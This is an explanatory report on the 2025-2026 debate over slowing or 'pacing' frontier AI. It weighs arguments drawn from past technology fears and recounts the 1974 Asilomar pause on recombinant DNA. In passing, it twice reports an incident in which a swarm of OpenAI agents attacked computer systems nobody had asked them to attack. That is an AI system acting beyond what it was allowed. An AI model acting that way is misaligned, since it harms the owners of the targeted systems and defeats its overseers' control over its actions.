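# Arguments from Past Technology Fears and the Decision to Slow Frontier AI

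## The debate over slowing AI and the appeal to past progress

Since 2023, researchers, company heads and politicians have argued over whether to deliberately slow the development of artificial intelligence (AI). The dispute concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in how fast those models improve, and a pause is a temporary stop. In 2026, people in the industry began using "pacing" to mean limiting capability gains to the speed of safety work.

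Opponents of slowing AI often argue that people feared earlier technologies too, that those fears proved wrong, and that present fears of AI are therefore probably wrong as well. This is the argument from past fears. Supporters of a slowdown respond by citing warnings that came true. How much the historical record supports either side depends on which cases one counts and how one scores them.

### From the pause letter to "pacing"

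In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. No leading laboratory did so. In late 2025 the institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public supported it. The AI Safety Newsletter reported that this call had over 50,000 signatories.

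In 2026, calls to slow AI began to come from inside the companies building it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, likened political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies signed a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Willison later gave the count as 1,324.

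The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing, which they believed nobody had. This was less than the headlines implied. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, backed the request and stressed that it concerned future coordination, not the current pace. American officials had already held up particular products that summer, though that is far from setting the pace of the whole industry. According to Fortune (2026), export controls led Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and officials' findings forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of a third.

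The usual argument for why a company that wants to slow down needs a government's help is that it faces a prisoner's dilemma, a term Axios used in the title of *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. A laboratory that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, so it keeps going even if it would prefer that everyone slowed.

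On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, moved from asking for tools to asking for a slower pace. He gave two reasons. AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and since about the summer this had sped up progress drastically. He also cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. His plan had three steps:

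1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside testers ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Bank supervisors already work this way. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once, without waiting for anyone else.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult without government support.
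3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other complies.

Amodei thought the 2023 pause proposal had come too early. He argued that researchers could now make use of the time, and that an extra year or two spent on alignment (getting models to act as their makers intend) could greatly reduce the danger.

Dario Amodei's competitors quickly agreed with him. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) collects the executives' statements. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, wrote "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, thought the direction was correct but the details were unfinished. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that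 progress would stay rapid but should be slower than it could be, and that slowing down was worth the drawbacks. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing" but objected to a handful of companies controlling it.

The statements led to less action than they had promised. The laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. Two months later, in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) found no new laws and no real enforcement.

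That was the setting for the sequel of 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", on the grounds that authoritarian states must not get there first, that the benefits are great and that safe construction is possible. He proposed a law with five elements, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarised:

- Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally.
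- Government or licensed testers examine models, with the power to block both releases and training.
- Outside evaluators work inside the laboratories.
- Companies wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days.
- Capability thresholds stop companies from training or deploying models whose safety has not kept up.

Anthropic also acted on its own, adopting a 14-day version of the waiting period and delaying training of its next model by at least six weeks. On the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, in which they asked for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Hassabis endorsed a British call for a global pact on human control of AI.

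Some of the harshest reactions came from people who want far more restraint. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, revised his earlier image of a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. After reading about the 14-day wait, he changed the 50 to 85, though he wants the car to stop. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, read OpenAI's proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. "Slowing AI" therefore covers very different positions, and a historical argument that supports a 14-day wait need not support a ban.

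### The case against

Opponents responded just as quickly. On 14 September President Trump telephoned Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, while Huang was on stage at a technology conference, and told the audience that the whole AI scare was a hoax. Stanciuc (2026), in *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*, reported that Huang, whose company sells most of the chips that frontier AI depends on, advised companies the next day to "run as fast as you can". According to 张 (2026), in *为AI要不要踩刹车吵翻天，科技巨头们是来真的吗？*, he also said that a company should pause if it feels out of control or thinks its product is unsafe. He opposes new laws and a collective slowdown, and trusts each company to decide when to slow down. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, described an interview in which he put the risk that AI ends the world by 2030 at zero.

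Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, gave the reasoning missing from Huang's slogans. He argued that people will not want AI agents that ignore their instructions, so a laboratory that neglects alignment will lose customers, and that it also faces "significant liability" for harm. In his view, every laboratory therefore already has a reason to train at whatever pace is safe, and can do so without the others.

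This argument is serious when applied to failures that customers notice and courts can assign damages for, but much weaker when the harm falls on strangers or the damage would exceed anything a company could pay. It also conflicts with what the heads of rival laboratories, who are in a position to know their own incentives, say about the race between them, which is that it pushes each of them to go faster than they think wise.

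Critics have questioned whether those calling for a slowdown are sincere. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford to follow but start-ups cannot. The investor Michael Burry said that a slowdown favours the leading companies and that talk of dangerous power is good advertising for a share sale. Karpf (2026), who favours regulation, observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow, and asked why the industry should police itself. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported that China had dismissed pacing as a "Cold War tactic".

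These are good reasons to want someone other than Amodei to write the rules, but they have little bearing on whether the hazard exists. Huang has a financial interest too, since Nvidia earns more when companies build faster, but that doesn't refute his arguments.

### How each side uses the past

*黄仁勋发声*, an article by 龙 for a Chinese financial news site, reports that Huang listed failed predictions about AI at the conference where Trump called. One was that AI would replace radiologists within five years, but Huang said the world now needs more radiologists than ever. Another was that AI would write 90% of code within six to twelve months. He added that people had thought GPT-2, an OpenAI text generator from 2019, and Meta's later Llama 3 were too dangerous to release. Huang concluded that all these claims were wrong and came from fear of the unknown.

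Most of the items on the list are forecasts about jobs and abilities, and only the ones about GPT-2 and Llama 3 are warnings of danger. The prediction about code may have been more early than wrong, since Amodei wrote in his June essay that models now produce most of the code at major AI companies. Still, Huang's point should be taken seriously, because people in this field have repeatedly made very confident predictions that did not come true on time, and some of them are now making new ones.

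On the other side, Dobie (2026), in *AI race needs human judgment and restraint*, a newspaper column of 6 December, recalled the 1955 manifesto in which Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists warned that nuclear weapons could end humanity. He wrote that treaties and mutual fear have managed that threat "so far." He also cited *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book about pesticides, which helped launch the environmental movement. He concluded that we should listen to the warnings this time too.

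Dobie's cases are also inconclusive. There has been no nuclear war, but that could be because the manifesto mattered a great deal or because of luck. Neither man told his audience how many other predictions or warnings he had passed over when choosing his examples.

Both supporters and opponents of a slowdown can be optimistic about technology. Amodei opened his September essay by calling AI potentially the latest in "a long line of technological miracles". He accepts the record of progress and still wants a slowdown, so that record alone cannot explain his disagreement with Huang.

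### Terms for arguing from a record

Forecasters describe this kind of reasoning using the terms "inside view" and "outside view". The inside view is a forecast from the details of the case at hand. For example, a homeowner might expect her kitchen renovation to take six weeks because she has a schedule and a builder she trusts, and has added up the days for each task. The outside view is a forecast from the record of similar cases, such as how long the last ten kitchen renovations on her street took.

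The ten kitchens are the reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how a new case will turn out. The base rate is the share of those cases that had a given outcome. If seven of the ten kitchens ran late, the base rate of lateness is 70%.

It is hard to choose which class of past cases to use. A homeowner with the only old house on her street might want to estimate whether her building work will run late. She could look at work on old houses in the next town, where nine in ten jobs ran late, or only at her own builder's jobs, where two in ten did. Both classes are defensible, but they give different estimates. The choice is harder still for AI, which could be classed with new technologies that frightened people, technologies whose own makers asked for restraint, or machines that help to design their successors, though the last class has hardly any members.

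A false alarm is a warning of a hazard that later evidence shows was absent or far smaller than claimed, as when a smoke detector goes off over burnt toast. A missed warning is a correct warning that people failed to act on in time, as when a mechanic tells a driver that the brakes are worn and they fail before the driver gets them repaired.

People easily mistake an averted danger for a false alarm. If a smoke detector sounds because a pan has caught fire and someone smothers the flames, a neighbour looking in the next morning sees an intact kitchen, just as they would if burnt toast had set it off. Anyone who counts past alarms about technology has to find out whether the danger behind each one was real.

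### Three tests for a historical case

To say that events proved the advocates of restraint "right" is too vague to be useful. The case histories in this report go through three tests:

1. Was the hazard real?
2. Did restraint reduce it?
3. Did restraint cost less than it saved?

Events vindicate the advocates of a slowdown only if the hazard is real, restraint reduces it, and the benefits of restraint outweigh the losses. Restraint can fail to reduce a real hazard, perhaps because the dangerous activity moves elsewhere.

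Whether the hazard was real is often the easiest question to answer, given a few decades of evidence. Judging whether restraint reduced the hazard is harder, because it means comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, which nobody observed. An unheeded warning therefore proves less than people who cite it suppose. It shows that the hazard was real, but if nobody held back, there was no restraint to evaluate.

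Supporters of restraint tend to say little about the harm a slowdown would do. That harm includes the effects of every delayed benefit, and the people who suffer them are hard to identify. Amodei gave the example of his father, who died of a disease for which a cure came only a few years later. Slower medical progress during those years would have led to more such deaths, but no one could have identified which deaths the slowdown caused.

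All three tests use hindsight, which the people who had to decide did not have. A decision's result does not settle whether it was reasonable given what they knew. A man who drives home drunk made a bad decision even if he arrives safely. Psychologists call the habit of judging decisions by their results "outcome bias."

Suppose an electrician tells a homeowner there is a 1 in 20 chance that the wiring in her walls is faulty. If it is, it will start a fire that does £200,000 of damage. Opening the walls to check the wiring and repair any fault costs £5,000. The expected loss from leaving the walls alone is one twentieth of £200,000, or £10,000, so she should pay for the check. Yet 19 out of 20 homeowners in her position will spend the £5,000 and find sound wiring. Although 95% of the electrician's warnings will be false alarms, his advice will have been good every time, provided that 1 in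 20 was his honest estimate.

An advocate of restraint who defends a past scare as "reasonable at the time" has to show what people knew then and why it justified the odds they gave. Otherwise, the same defense would excuse any scare. Each historical case therefore needs two separate judgments, one on how the restraint turned out and one on whether the people who chose it had good grounds.

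## Forms of the argument from past fears

The argument from past fears has several versions, which differ greatly in strength. Some people cite a single fear that did not come true. Others make a claim about what happened, on average, to societies that blocked change. Rebutting the single example does not rebut the claim about averages, though both sides often argue as if one reply answered every version.

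### The coffee story

One form of the argument relies on a single story, often about coffee. People who use it point out that kings and queens once feared people would plot revolution in coffee houses, yet today people drink coffee without worry, and they conclude that AI will be fine too. According to the blogger algon33's October 2025 essay *The Doomers Were Right*, Yann LeCun, one of the scientists behind modern AI, has made this comparison.

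Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who worries about advanced AI, objected that the conclusion doesn't follow. In his parody of the argument, somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish, so AI must be a fish.

He then considered two hidden premises that might rescue the argument, though neither has much to do with coffee. The speaker might mean that most technologies turn out well, but people tell the same kind of story about overpopulation and global cooling, which are not technologies. Or the speaker might mean that people who predict doom have always been wrong, since the world has never ended. But people who worried about overpopulation expected many deaths, not the death of everyone, and mass deaths have happened, as in the Black Death and the Second World War.

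The story proves that a fear can be mistaken, but almost everyone already accepts that, so it gives them no reason to change their minds. Similarly, someone who doubts that his lottery ticket will win has no reason to reconsider when he hears about a past winner.

How the speaker found the example also matters. Alexander imagined somebody arguing that Russia will win its war with Ukraine because it has good tanks. If a hundred such factors affect a war and the two sides are roughly matched, each side will be ahead on some of them. A speaker who went looking for Russian advantages was bound to find one, so the tanks are almost no evidence that Russia will win. They would be slight evidence if the speaker had learned about the tanks by chance.

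To illustrate the difference, suppose a jar holds 100 marbles, each standing for a past fear, red if it was a false alarm and blue if the danger was real. A listener knows that the jar holds either 90 red marbles or 10, and thinks the two equally likely. If a blindfolded friend draws a red marble, that result is nine times as likely with 90 reds as with 10, so the listener should now be 90% confident that the jar holds 90. If the friend looks inside and picks a red marble on purpose, he could have done so in either case, so the listener should stay at 50%. An opponent of slowing AI who tells the coffee story chose it knowing that the fear was a false alarm, so the story shouldn't change the listener's estimate either.

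Even a past fear chosen at random would only be evidence about fears in general. Alexander doubted that one random case should count for much compared with direct evidence about whether a particular thing is dangerous.

Coffee is also a poor example of a false alarm, because kings had good reason to worry about coffee houses. They helped people to organise, and Alexander credits them with a part in England's Glorious Revolution of 1688 and in the French Revolution.

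### Panics as a rule of thumb

Some speakers go further, citing several cases and claiming a pattern. Quillette's *The Fallacy of Techno Optimism* (2019) quotes the first episode of Pessimists Archive, a podcast about old fears of new things: "We all know how the phone, the bicycle, and the novel turned out." The producers then asked why people keep insisting that this time is different. Sarah Guo, founder of the venture capital firm Conviction, told a conference that people had once expected everything from trains to electricity to end the world.

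Adding more cases does little to strengthen the argument if the speaker picks them all in the same way. A podcast about foolish fears, for example, would leave out tobacco. To show that people panic too much, a speaker would have to compare how often people panicked over nothing with how often they ignored something dangerous. Alexander listed tobacco, OxyContin, al-Qaeda and the tensions in Europe before 1914 among the dangers that people took too lightly. He suspected that nobody had made the comparison and that it might be impossible. Some researchers have tried to count past alarms, but their counts are also biased.

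The share of scares that prove false is easy to confuse with the share of real dangers that people overlook. Suppose history contains 100 scares, of which 80 were false alarms and 20 concerned real dangers, plus 60 real dangers that nobody worried about. A new warning would then have an 80% chance of being false, but people would have overlooked 60 of the 80 real dangers, or three quarters. In this invented history most scares are false and people are also bad at noticing danger, so both sides' favourite maxims are true. A decision-maker considering a particular warning needs the rate for scares. Even then, a 20% chance that the warning is right may be ample reason to act, as it was for the homeowner with suspect wiring.

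Anyone who counts past technology scares also has to establish what people were afraid of. Victorian doctors speculated that the jolting and speed of trains could injure the brain and drive passengers mad. They were wrong, but they were not predicting the end of the world. New Yorkers in the late 1880s feared overhead electric wires after a lineman, John Feeks, died among them in full view of the street, and they demanded that the companies put the wires underground. The wires were a real hazard, so it would be a mistake to count this fear as a false alarm about electricity.

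algon33 makes this complaint about the whole standard list. Machines did put textile workers out of work. Books did make people worse at memorising, as Socrates is supposed to have warned. Coffee houses did upset the social order. The blogger adds that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works, that divorce rates soared once divorce became easier, and that the critics of Dungeons & Dragons, a fantasy game they called a gateway to devil worship, had a point too. On this view many of the predicted effects arrived, and later generations stopped minding them.

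Readers accused algon33 of cherry-picking. They pointed to failed predictions, such as the many dates preachers have set for the Rapture, and noted that Satanism remains a tiny religion. The charge is only half right, because the core examples come from the sceptics' own list and algon33 did not have to search history for convenient ones. If the fears that sceptics most like to cite as foolish turn out to be partly correct, their list is weaker evidence than they think.

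The cherry-picking is in how algon33 judges the examples. Critics of Dungeons & Dragons predicted devil worship, and algon33 counts them as right partly because nobody now is surprised by an orc or a devil as the hero of a story. By a standard that loose, almost any warning would count as correct. algon33 also gives no evidence for the claim about reading.

The blogger admits that the old predictions were often vague, that many of the dangers never appeared, and that books, looms and the rest were worth having. If so, restraint would have done more harm than good, and the people who wanted it were not proved right, even where the hazard was real. But a count of false alarms should still separate dangers that never appeared from those people got used to, because people can only get used to a change they survive.

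### Hanson on blocked changes

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, makes the strongest version of the argument, partly because he doesn't claim that past fears were foolish. He grants that each big change probably did carry a risk of huge losses. His argument concerns what happened when people acted on their fears, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Over the last few centuries, opponents of big changes often managed to block them, at least in one region for a time.
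2. On average, this went badly for the regions that did it.
3. Most big changes were unprecedented in some respect, so being unprecedented does not set AI apart.
4. AI belongs in the same class as those earlier changes.
5. Anyone who wants to block AI therefore needs concrete reasons to expect it to turn out unusually badly compared with that record.

Hanson gives no figures for his empirical claims about how often people blocked changes and how the blocking regions fared. To test them, a researcher would have to list big changes before looking at how they turned out, find the regions that blocked each one, match each of those regions with a similar one that went ahead, and compare the two over decades. The matching is essential because a government that bans a useful machine may also govern badly in other ways, so its country might have stagnated even with the machine.

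AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* gives part of such a list, naming technologies that existing institutions have held back for a long time. These include nuclear power and geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Opposition from scientists and activists has prevented even research into geoengineering. This example also shows how hard it would be to fill in the results. Nobody knows whether the world is better or worse off without that research, because we can't observe what would have happened if it had gone ahead.

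A comparison of regions would also miss harm that crosses borders. A country that bans power looms can see what it has given up from its neighbour's cheap cloth. But if the neighbour's new technology poisons the air over both countries, the cautious country suffers harm without the benefit, while its neighbour bears only part of the harm it causes. Comparing the two countries would then make caution look worse than it was.

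An average is also a poor guide to a loss larger than any in the record. Suppose that 1 big change in 200 would ruin civilisation beyond recovery. The chance that 100 changes in a row would all avoid ruin is (199/200)^100, or about 61%, so a clean record of that length would be more likely than not even if the risk were real. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI, has answered people who say that the world has never ended by noting that if it had, nobody would be here to include it in the record.

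Hanson's premise about novelty holds partly because anything will set a record if one describes it in enough ways. On a single street, one house may be the tallest, another the oldest, and another the only one with a fig tree. Hanson is therefore right that slowdown advocates can't rely on the bare fact that AI is new, but they can explain why a particular novelty matters. Many earlier changes went well because people noticed the harm and corrected it, so a feature that prevented correction would matter in a way that record size or speed might not. A researcher could test this by checking which kinds of novelty in past changes went with worse outcomes.

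Hanson considers several features that supposedly set AI apart. He denies that AIs are an alien species, that they will merge into a single agent, or that the change is beyond forecasting. He would address lost jobs through insurance and modestly deter the worse scenarios through legal liability. The remaining differences, such as greater intelligence, a capacity to lie and faster change, don't persuade him that AI falls outside the class. He sees AIs as humanity's descendants, which inherit human values because their makers distil human behaviour and ideals from text. He accepts that descendants might kill their ancestors but thinks it unlikely.

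These are claims about how AI works, so Hanson's argument rests only partly on history. He uses the outside view to estimate what happens to societies that block big changes, but he needs the inside view to classify AI as one of those changes. Evidence from AI systems can therefore support or weaken his argument. The unrequested attack by OpenAI's agents that Amodei cited is some evidence against the picture of AIs as obliging heirs, though one incident cannot settle what future systems will inherit.

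The demand for concrete reasons is a rule about who has to make the case, so no data could confirm it. Slowdown advocates can accept it, as Amodei in effect does. Hanson also takes away one of their popular replies. People who fear AI often mention that they welcomed every earlier technology, but he observes that most opponents of past changes had welcomed some earlier ones too. (He has separate objections to a pause, which are that people would learn little during it and that nobody might ever lift it.)

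His rule is useful against advocates on the other side who answer every historical comparison by saying that superintelligence will be unlike anything before it. Because superintelligence doesn't yet exist, nobody can check this claim against a record, and no past case could count against it.

### Is technology one class?

Elmore's main objection is to treating "technology" as a single class. It covers controlled fire, ploughs, hair clips, glucose monitors for diabetics and computer viruses, and she argues that such a mixture has no useful tendency to be good or bad. She calls this a bucket error, meaning the treatment of several different things as one because they share a mental container. She adds that people who celebrate technology's record tend to leave out nuclear and chemical weapons. Governments have banned or restricted these weapons, with no obvious harm to the world. She thinks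 one could call AI a weapon just as accurately as a technology, or an alien mind once it reaches human level.

The point about weapons counts heavily against any general claim that feared technologies turn out well. It also affects Hanson's average, because counting the ban on chemical weapons as a blocked change improves the record of blocking. Whoever compiles the list must therefore decide how to classify such cases before seeing how they affect the result. Elmore's own alternatives are less helpful. Calling AI a weapon assumes much of what she needs to prove, and there is no base rate for alien minds because none has ever arrived.

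One can defend a general presumption that new technology is good while allowing exceptions, as most people do with the rule that lying is wrong. They accept that a few lies are justified, but following the rule still leads them to look for strong reasons before they lie. Elmore herself thinks that technological progress as a whole has done more good than harm. She and her critics disagree mainly about how much evidence it takes to overturn the presumption. A person can believe that AI will probably be wonderful and still consider a 10% chance of catastrophe far too high, especially if the change would be hard to reverse.

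Some defenders go further and argue that for a technology nobody has built yet, the broadest reference class is the only rational choice because it contains the most examples. More examples reduce random error, but they don't correct the bias from a badly chosen class. A pet shop with records of a million animals, mostly goldfish and hamsters, could calculate the average lifespan of a pet to the nearest day and still underestimate a parrot's lifespan by decades.

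### AI as normal technology

A narrower comparison avoids some of these problems. In April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI was a general-purpose technology like electricity, the car and the internet (Thompson, 2026, *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*). They group AI with electricity because of how such technologies spread, not because past fears were foolish.

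They divide the process into stages, each with its own speed limit. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people adopt the products, and organisations slowly change around them. When factory owners first replaced steam engines with electric power, they gained little. The large gains came only after owners had rearranged whole factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers, about 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station.

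Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to take decades to spread. In earlier work, they examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as the risk that someone will commit a crime, and found that most still ran on decades-old statistical techniques. They also cite an August 2024 survey which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI. Most of them used it rarely, so their use came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

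The argument links this history to policy through the premise that AI's benefits and harms both arise mainly when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it. If deployment is slow, society has time to notice trouble and respond, so drastic limits on development are unnecessary.

Narayanan and Kapoor draw more cautious conclusions from the past than many who cite them. They assume that familiar patterns of diffusion will hold for AI "in the absence of specific evidence to the contrary", but they deny that any useful reference class exists for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe. So they don't argue that AI will probably be safe because electricity was.

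*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) explains that the economic and safety arguments for its view are largely separate. The economic argument rests on slow diffusion, and the safety argument rests mainly on the claim that people can control AI systems without first solving alignment, using tools such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can access. A reader can therefore accept one and reject the other. Thompson does roughly this, agreeing with the guide about jobs but thinking that the risks of AI justify extraordinary government action.

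Kapoor and Narayanan replied to him in 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They concede that slow diffusion offers no protection against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before doing harm. They support their case with different precedents. The American government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later undid the restrictions, and online banking came to depend on encryption. In 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime.

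Kapoor and Narayanan hand-picked their cases too, but they include some that favour intervention, which suggests they weren't only looking for support for their own view. After terrorists began using dynamite, Americans accepted more government surveillance. When worms first spread across the internet, attackers had the advantage for a while, and Kapoor and Narayanan think government action to improve security could plausibly have reduced the damage.

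The AI Futures Project, a group that expects AI to advance very fast and includes Alexander, disputes the comparison with electricity. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the most eager users, not the most careful ones, determine how fast AI is adopted. It cites surveys in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and use of AI among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Much of this use bypassed institutions, since a doctor can type a treatment plan into a chatbot without waiting for the hospital to buy anything. The surveys count people who use AI at all, while Narayanan and Kapoor count hours of use and reorganised work, so the two descriptions could both be accurate.

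The AI Futures Project raises the more serious objection that a company using its models to build better models faces little regulation, has the most skilled users in the world, and doesn't have to wait for factories to move their machines. If the danger arises inside such a company, the slow pace of electrification gives little reason to expect the danger to develop slowly too.

Narayanan took up this possibility in a July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, where he said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He doubts that self-improvement would lead automatically to superintelligence, because many obstacles lie outside the laboratory. A new medical treatment, for instance, often needs trials with thousands of people that take 10 to 15 years. This is a good reason to expect cures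 to arrive slowly but a weaker reason to expect the same of harm, as he and Kapoor had already accepted in the case of attackers.

If Amodei is right that AI is already speeding up work on its successors, the exception Narayanan made to his framework may be starting to apply, and a comparison with electricity would need a new defence.

One critic suspects in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and admits to sharing that wish. This may well be so, but it doesn't refute the essay.

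### Rutherford, Szilard and selected examples on the other side

Advocates of a slowdown also cite a story from the history of technology. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms. Less than 24 hours later another physicist, Leo Szilard, conceived the nuclear chain reaction. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who warns about the dangers of AI, has used the story against people who are sure superintelligence is impossible.

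Alexander liked Russell's story about Rutherford when he first heard it, but while criticising the coffee argument he realised that the two have the same form. Rutherford called something impossible and was wrong, so experts may be wrong when they call superintelligence impossible. Russell chose this example from the whole history of expert opinion, just as others chose coffee from the whole history of alarm. An opponent could reply with perpetual motion machines, which physicists also called impossible and nobody has built. To learn how far to trust such verdicts, one would need to list things that leading experts had declared impossible, without regard to the outcome, and work out what share later happened.

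The story is also only about whether something can exist, so someone could accept everything Russell wants to draw from it and still expect superintelligence to be harmless.

A single example can refute a claim that allows no exceptions. The coffee story refutes the claim that everything people fear turns out to be dangerous, but nobody believes that claim. The Rutherford story refutes the claim that something cannot happen if the best-qualified person says it can't, and people do sometimes argue as if that were true. Rutherford's mistake provides no estimate of the risk from AI, but it is a fair answer to anyone who would accept Huang's figure of zero solely because he is an expert.

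## Asilomar: the 1974 pause in genetic engineering

In July 1974, eleven American biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments in genetic engineering, and their colleagues did. Supporters of slowing AI cite the episode to show that researchers can hold back from exciting work before anyone gets hurt. Opponents cite it as a false alarm, since the feared epidemics never came. Both descriptions are largely accurate, so its lesson for AI depends on what was lost by pausing and what the biologists could have known.

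Scientists make recombinant DNA by cutting pieces of DNA from different organisms and joining them together. A bacterium that takes up the joined DNA copies it each time it divides and may also make the protein it codes for. Factories now produce human insulin this way.

### From one experiment to a worldwide pause

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was preparing to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His laboratory planned to put the hybrid into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Janet Mertz, one of his students, described the plan at a summer course, and Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, called Berg to object. Pollack feared that escaped bacteria might carry cancer-causing genes into people. Berg postponed that part of the work. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi,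 2025), the experiments of Mertz and her fellow student John Morrow set off excitement as well as fear.

Two years later, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer found a much easier way to splice genes. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) reports that Berg then received calls from scientists who wanted the materials for what he called "some kind of horror experiment". When he asked whether they had considered the dangers, he found that they hadn't.

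The National Academy of Sciences asked Berg to look into the matter, and his committee published its answer as a letter. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), Berg, David Baltimore, Boyer and eight others asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment:

- giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, where such bacteria did not already have it
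- joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria or other viruses

For experiments that put animal DNA into bacteria, the signers asked colleagues only to think carefully first. They admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments would be postponed or possibly abandoned.

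The pause was therefore narrow, and it lasted only seven months. Many scientists disliked it, but Berg and Singer (1995) report in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that everyone observed it.

### Matching containment to risk

About 150 scientists, some 60 of them from outside the United States, met from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. According to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), their central difficulty was that they knew too little to judge the hazards and could learn more only by doing the experiments they were thinking of forbidding. Donald Fredrickson became director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, later in 1975.

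James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and had signed the letter, now wanted the pause lifted without the strict rules that one working group proposed. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months. On the third evening, lawyers told the scientists how courts might treat them if somebody fell ill, which made them more eager to agree on something. The organisers wrote a statement overnight. Only four or five people voted against it the next day, including Watson and Cohen, who had also signed the letter.

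The rule they adopted was that the strength of containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels:

| Estimated risk | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
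| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes spray |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from mammals or animal viruses into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, weakened bacteria |
| High | Making organisms that could seriously endanger workers or the public | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated exhaust air, bacteria tested for inability to live outside |

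Scientists were still to defer a few experiments altogether, including work with DNA from highly dangerous microbes and with toxin genes.

At the meeting, Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge in England, urged colleagues to breed weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. Such bacteria provide a second barrier after the laboratory's walls and filters. If one bacterium in 1,000 gets past the walls and filters, and one escaped bacterium in 100 million survives, the chance that any given bacterium does both is one in 100 billion, provided that the barriers fail independently.

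The organisers also wanted protection to be strongest at the start. They wrote that many hazards might turn out smaller than they suspected, and proposed yearly meetings to revise the levels of protection.

### The rules and the Cambridge dispute

An NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules the day after the conference. The NIH issued its full guidelines on 23 June 1976. They bound researchers funded by the NIH, who made up much of the field.

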